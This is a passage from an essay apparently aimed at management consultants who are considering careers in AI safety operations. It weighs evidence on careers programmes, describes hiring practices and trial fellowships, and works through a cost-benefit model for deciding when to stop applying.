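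A commenter from MATS replied that its main aim is to get people into AI safety careers faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. The commenter also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the investigations. Coefficient Giving may have done the same for Consultants for Impact, in which case it has evidence that outsiders can't check. 80,000 Hours once reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it had not otherwise been considering. It would help if Consultants for Impact asked employers after every hire whether they would otherwise have considered that person, and asking would take almost no effort.

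*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a study from Harvard's People Lab, uses a better method. It compares people who took part in one of four US public-service fellowships with finalists who did not become fellows. The finalists had wanted the same thing and nearly got it, so they are a much better comparison group than the general public. The study covered 2,141 people and took their job histories from public professional profiles rather than a survey.

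The researchers used difference-in-differences. They measured how much each group's rate of government employment changed after the application, then subtracted the finalists' change from the fellows' change. If, for example, the rate rose from 10% to 70% among fellows and from 10% to 40% among finalists, the estimated effect would be 60 minus 30, or 30 percentage points. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that without the fellowship both rates would have changed by the same amount. That assumption would fail if the selectors had chosen people whose careers were about to advance faster anyway.

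The actual estimate was also 30 points in the first year after the fellowship. The gap then narrowed but remained eight years after the fellowship began. Because 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point, a programme that claimed credit for every fellow who did so would have overstated its effect considerably. Consultants for Impact should not be expected to have an effect of the same size, because these fellows spent one or two years in a government post and some could be hired directly afterwards, which is a much stronger intervention than a careers call.

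The design could carry over, though. Consultants for Impact takes applications for its career conversations, so if it turns some people away, it could compare where they and the people it advised were working eighteen months later. Thomas-Walters proposes a version of this for AI safety programmes that compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off score. The main obstacle is sample size. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 6% rate of career moves from a 3% rate takes about 750 people in each group. Consultants for Impact could not have reached that number in 2024, and would probably still have to pool its data with similar organisations.

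### Do they do the jobs well?

Even a perfect study of this kind would show only that a programme got people hired, not that they were good at the job. There is no systematic evidence on how well former consultants do AI safety operations work. Nobody has published a comparison of them with other people in similar jobs, or even a count of how many stayed and were promoted.

The nearest thing to evidence is the account in the 2026 interviews of a senior outsider who picked up the field within weeks and made an organisation much more efficient. The interviewers don't say whether this person had been a consultant. The account is also one employer's recollection of a good hire, and people are less likely to volunteer stories about bad ones. Another interviewee described insiders with no operations background who ran operations and made decisions as researchers would. Their work had to be corrected,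 and they needed extra training. These accounts suggest that professional experience helps, but they provide little evidence about consulting in particular, and the most experienced recruiter in the group preferred people from nonprofits.

Employers who put commitment first expect skilled outsiders to get mission-critical decisions wrong, while those who put skill first expect committed amateurs to run things badly. Both predictions are plausible, and a modest study could test them. Ten organisations could record the previous career of every generalist they hire, how much each knew about AI safety at the start, how colleagues rated their work after a year, and whether they were still there after two. Whoever made the hire should not rate the work, because they have an interest in the hire looking like a good decision.

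Such a study would still cover only the people who got hired. If employers ask more of consultants than of insiders, the few consultants they hire will look impressive, even if most of those rejected would have struggled. But some hiring managers who have spent their careers inside the field find a consulting background hard to assess, so they may be rejecting people who would have done well.

Employers' impressions are a poor substitute for such a study. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who went back over earlier ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings had often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two researchers who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". A hiring manager who has met only a few consultants has less evidence to judge by than this senior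 researcher, who knew the field well.

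## Getting hired and testing fit

Much of what outsiders have written about trying to get into AI safety is discouraging. The pair who interviewed employers in 2026 followed up with 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals attempting the move and seven with organisation leaders and people who work on hiring. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields including consulting, law and operations, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven could no longer justify the effort, and five had begun building something of their own instead.

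Most of these professionals came forward after reading the pair's first article, which described how hard the field is to enter, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Their study is useful for identifying problems, but not for estimating how common they are.

Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work as a side project while volunteering for two AI safety organisations. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no contract. Karen Maria Alston, commenting on the post, wondered whether the process favours people who can afford long uncertainty over those who would contribute most. Marais replied that this might partly suit a field that depends on a small pool of donors. That may be true, but someone who lasts a year without pay may just have more savings.

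Accounts by former consultants are rarer. Moneer, who had more than 14 years' experience in people leadership, project management and consulting for social causes, took a sabbatical in 2024. Moneer spent about 40% of it on applications and work tests, and about 20% each on networking, study and unpaid consulting, having more than 100 one-to-one conversations and advising six organisations along the way. By July 2025 Moneer was a career adviser at Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk, and was answering questions in that role in *AMA*, a session on the EA Forum. Because the sabbatical led to a job advising other people on the same move, it is weak evidence of how consultants fare in operations.

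### Learning the field and meeting people

The steps are to learn the field, meet people in it, choose target jobs, try the work without committing much time, apply, and decide whether to continue. A consultant can do nearly all of this while still employed.

Most people start with an introductory course, such as BlueDot Impact's. After that they can take more courses or look for practical experience. Mark Aiken, another commenter on Marais's post, thought working or volunteering for an organisation was probably the fastest way to learn once someone had the basics. But he had also met mid-career and senior people who couldn't get into the field after their first courses. Someone signing up for a third course is often stuck. It would be better to write two pages on a current question, such as whether a particular nonprofit should double its staff this year, and ask someone in the field to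 criticise them.

In the first round of interviews, four participants said they mostly hired generalists through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. They approached people they already knew, took suggestions from departing colleagues, or remembered someone from a conference. Ben West, the hiring manager who commented on Marais's post, explained that he can ask people he knows well for a "highly skilled generalist" and trust them to apply his standard, though he admits that this keeps his hiring inside his own circle.

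A consultant can get introductions through Consultants for Impact, go to conferences, or write directly to people who do the job they want. Encouragement is poor evidence of progress because it is easy to give. Marais, for example, heard from two careers services, and again at a conference, that the field needed web design skills. A more useful question is, "Would you interview me for this job, and if not, what is missing?" If twenty conversations bring praise but no introduction, task or vacancy, the consultant is probably aiming at the wrong jobs or describing their experience badly.

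Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes, is building a directory that could make contacts less important. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, organisations will share data on consenting applicants and participants, and hiring managers will be able to search it. An early pilot was planned for summer 2026. The directory will mainly help people who have already applied for something, which is a small extra reason to apply.

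### Choosing jobs to aim for

Job advertisements are an unreliable guide to the work. Five of the professionals described listings that combined several different jobs, apparently because someone had collected every task that nobody was doing. Aiken gave the example of an "HR manager" post at a growing organisation. He might apply because he has run recruitment from start to finish, then find that the employer wanted an expert in pay and in employment law across several countries.

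Consultants should therefore choose jobs by their duties, and pick one or two kinds that match something they have actually run. Before applying, they can ask the hiring manager what the new person would do in the first three months. A CV that changes completely with each application is a warning sign. One interviewee kept trying different descriptions of the same career, depending on whether the employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence, and could never tell which standard applied.

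### Trying the work before resigning

Most consultants have yet to prove that they can run something, so a good trial should let them do so. Both sides would learn more if the consultant organised a hiring round and saw it through until someone accepted the job than if they wrote a strategy paper, which would mostly repeat what they already do. Aiken suggested that organisations offer short assignments of this kind, such as streamlining recruitment or reviewing templates for legal agreements.

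A consultant may have to propose the project, and should first check what outside work their firm allows. The project needs a written scope, an end date and preferably a fee, since Marais had heard rumours of exploitation among newcomers who felt they had to work unpaid. The project has gone badly if nobody uses the result, or if the consultant enjoyed designing the new process but resented the weeks spent getting it to work.

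The fellowship cFactual runs with Consultants for Impact would be a more structured trial, but it is not currently accepting applications. It lasts three to six months and pays most fellows between $2,000 and $6,000 a month, far less than a consulting salary. One fellow received an offer from the Centre for Effective Altruism and another went on to a GovAI fellowship, but these examples come from testimonials cFactual selected. Fellows find out whether they like the field and can meet its standards of reasoning, but they learn less about running an organisation.

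The Generator Residency in Berkeley is closer to the actual jobs. Kairos runs it with Constellation, which hosts people working on AI safety. The first cohort of 27 residents spent three months there in summer 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. One resident was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of their time recruiting, which included writing job descriptions and approaching candidates. Another interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and built a series of workshops on managing people.

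The organisers hope that most residents who want a full-time job at an impactful organisation will have one within twelve months, so the results won't be clear until the second half of 2027. They are inviting people to register interest in future cohorts. A comment on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, apparently by the organisers, said they had aimed their outreach mainly at people who run effective altruism and AI safety groups, so consultants were not their main audience. Gen Stream, a programme for generalists in London, might suit someone who can't spend a summer in California, but it is at an early stage and may not run a cohort.

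For an experienced consultant, the better first step may be Lateral Workshop, which two of the residents organised. It brought professionals from other fields to Berkeley from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 September 2026, at no cost to them, and offered introductions, advice on where their experience might be useful and information about career-transition grants. Its talks and conversations don't test whether someone can do the work, but attending takes only a day or so of annual leave. People can register interest in later workshops.

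### Advising from outside

Some consultants may do more good by staying in consulting and working for AI safety organisations. Good Ventures' *Successif — AI Safety Management Consulting* records a $227,000 grant in June 2025 for RAISEimpact, a programme that helps the leaders of these organisations find and fix problems in management and culture. The grant is now eighteen months old, so anyone hoping to work with the programme should check that it still has funding. Independent firms offer similar help. Proof Consulting's *Management Consulting and AI Safety* advertises strategic planning, operations and project management for AI safety organisations.

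Former consultants already do this work. The leaders listed in cFactual's *Strategists Strategy Fellows AI Safety EA Meta Other* include Tim Shavers, a former global director of strategy and innovation at McKinsey, and Jona Glade, who worked at BCG and co-founded cFactual and the network that became Consultants for Impact. A GovAI director who had used cFactual welcomed consulting "without all the fluff and grandstanding" he associated with commercial firms.

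Advising lets consultants use their existing skills to help several organisations that may not need a full-time strategist. But the adviser still moves on before the results are known, and there are few such jobs. When cFactual published its hiring page, it had two full-time employees, four fellows and several contractors.

### Applying

AI has made written applications much less useful to employers. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Hiring staff reported spending between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate, so reading them all would take 6 to 56 hours. Recruiters also described CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and an applicant who couldn't talk on a call about the experience listed on their own CV. Consultants learn to tailor every document to its reader, but here too much polish can look like fraud,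 so specific facts that a referee could confirm are safer.

Consultants also have to explain in plain words what they did. "Managed four people for eleven months, and took over the new payroll system when it fell behind" is much clearer than "led the operating-model workstream". Some managers will still have fixed ideas about applicants' backgrounds. Several people in AI safety told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, much of it in government, that former officials were too rigid, although the specialist's job had involved constant decisions under uncertainty.

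Work tests give outsiders their best chance. Employers in the first round of interviews relied most on a test of practical skill for operations jobs, though they disagreed about almost everything else. One organisation found that some candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. A consultant can practise by sorting fifteen competing requests in an hour, then writing down what to do first, what to drop and how sure they are. Some tests are badly designed, though, and one candidate's test covered different skills from those in the job description.

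West doubted the common advice to write publicly about AI safety. He thought candidates should "clearly demonstrate success" in the work they want to be hired for, which is seldom writing. A reference from a completed project would probably help a consultant get an operations job more than ten essays would.

Employers often give little or no feedback, so candidates should record the stage at which each application fails. Repeated rejection at the CV stage points to an unclear CV or a lack of contacts. Failed work tests suggest a skill gap or a writing style the employer distrusts. Someone who repeatedly reaches the final interview but gets no offer should ask whether the employer doubted their knowledge or their commitment.

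### How employers can avoid rejecting the wrong people

Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they knew the vocabulary. A consultant who has worried about AI for two years but has never been to a conference would do badly on all of them.

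An employer can assess knowledge and commitment separately. To see how quickly finalists learn, it can send them all the same five-page briefing a few days ahead and ask them to reason through a decision the organisation has faced. To assess commitment, it can ask what they have already done or given up because of their concern about AI, and what would make them leave. Interviewers should score both before discussing them, then decide whether the job would give the candidate time to learn what they don't yet know. Someone who has done the job should help design and mark the work test, since eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning to judge skills outside research.

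Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. This can make sense when a bad hire would have access to sensitive plans or speak for the organisation in public. It makes less sense for a three-month project, which is another reason to offer such projects to outsiders.

### The argument against trying

MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, argues that careers organisations may be encouraging too many people to attempt the move. The example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity and has saved enough for six months without work. Her search is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds what she loses by not earning. In simplified form, the chance of success she needs from each application is:

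monthly cost of searching ÷ (applications per month × value to her of getting the job)

If Alice cares strongly about doing the work herself, this figure can be very low, and it can be rational for her to make an attempt that will probably fail. The benefit to the field depends on how much better her work would be than the next candidate's. If the best candidates are only somewhat better than the rest, that difference is too small to make up for her pay cut and lost donations. If a few candidates are enormously better, it may be worth having many people try so that those few are found.

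Nobody has measured which of these is true. Even in the second case, the model predicts too many applicants, because another application costs Alice only about $690 and she has reason to keep applying long after her attempts stop helping the field. Under one set of assumptions, the best number of applicants was about 11,600, but people would keep entering until there were more than 178,000. The organisations that encourage them don't bear the losses when they fail. In an earlier version, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, MacKinlay accepts that a field may rationally allow many individual failures but thinks it owes it to people to be open about them.

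One commenter, who was considering AI safety work but gave only to animal charities, said the choice is harder to model when the job and the donations serve different causes. MacKinlay agreed that converting both to dollars hides several personal judgements. A stronger reply is that a suitable consultant displaces hardly anyone if generalists are as scarce as employers report. The model treats Alice as a random draw from the pool, but someone who has run a 25-person group has some idea of how they compare with the rest of it. They still need evidence from employers that they are suitable, since many of the people those employers reject presumably thought they were suitable too.

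Most of Alice's costs also come from the months without pay. MacKinlay recommends applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one, and staying put if a major funder refuses a career-transition grant. One person who made the move successfully found these grants hard to understand and navigate from outside, so a refusal may be weaker evidence about a candidate's ability than MacKinlay supposes, but it is still a good reason to keep the salary. The argument is therefore much stronger against quitting to look for a job than against looking while employed.

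### Deciding when to stop

Suppose a consultant takes home $10,000 a month, spends $5,000, and has $30,000 in savings beyond an emergency reserve. The job they want would pay $7,000 a month after tax, and any one application has a 5% chance of leading to an offer. All these figures are illustrative.

If they resign, their savings last six months. They should stop applying for AI safety jobs after four, because finding an ordinary job could easily take the other two. At two careful applications a month, they would make eight and have about a 34% chance of at least one offer. They would also have spent $20,000 of their savings and given up $40,000 in pay. If they stay in their job and make one application a month, they would make twelve in a year and have about a 46% chance of at least one offer, with no loss of income. Both percentages are probably too high, since someone who is wrong for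 one job is likely to be wrong for similar ones. A hiring process that takes eight months would also outlast the savings, even if it began on the day they resigned.

The pay cut is $36,000 a year, or $108,000 over three years. If the consultant values three years of the work at $208,000, getting the job is worth $100,000 to them after the cut. Searching full-time costs $10,000 a month and produces two applications, so each application needs a 5% chance of success to break even, which is the chance assumed here. If they apply in the evenings and count their time at $500 per application, each needs only a 0.5% chance.

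This consultant should keep the job and set a date now to stop applying, say twelve months after the first application. If none of the first six applications gets past the CV stage, they should fix the CV or find a referee before sending a seventh. At twelve months they should stop unless they are in the final stages somewhere, an organisation has asked for more of their work, or they have won a paid place on a trial programme. Repeatedly being told they are needed should not count as a reason to extend. If they stop, they can donate some of the money a sabbatical would have cost, advise organisations part-time, and apply again after running something larger.
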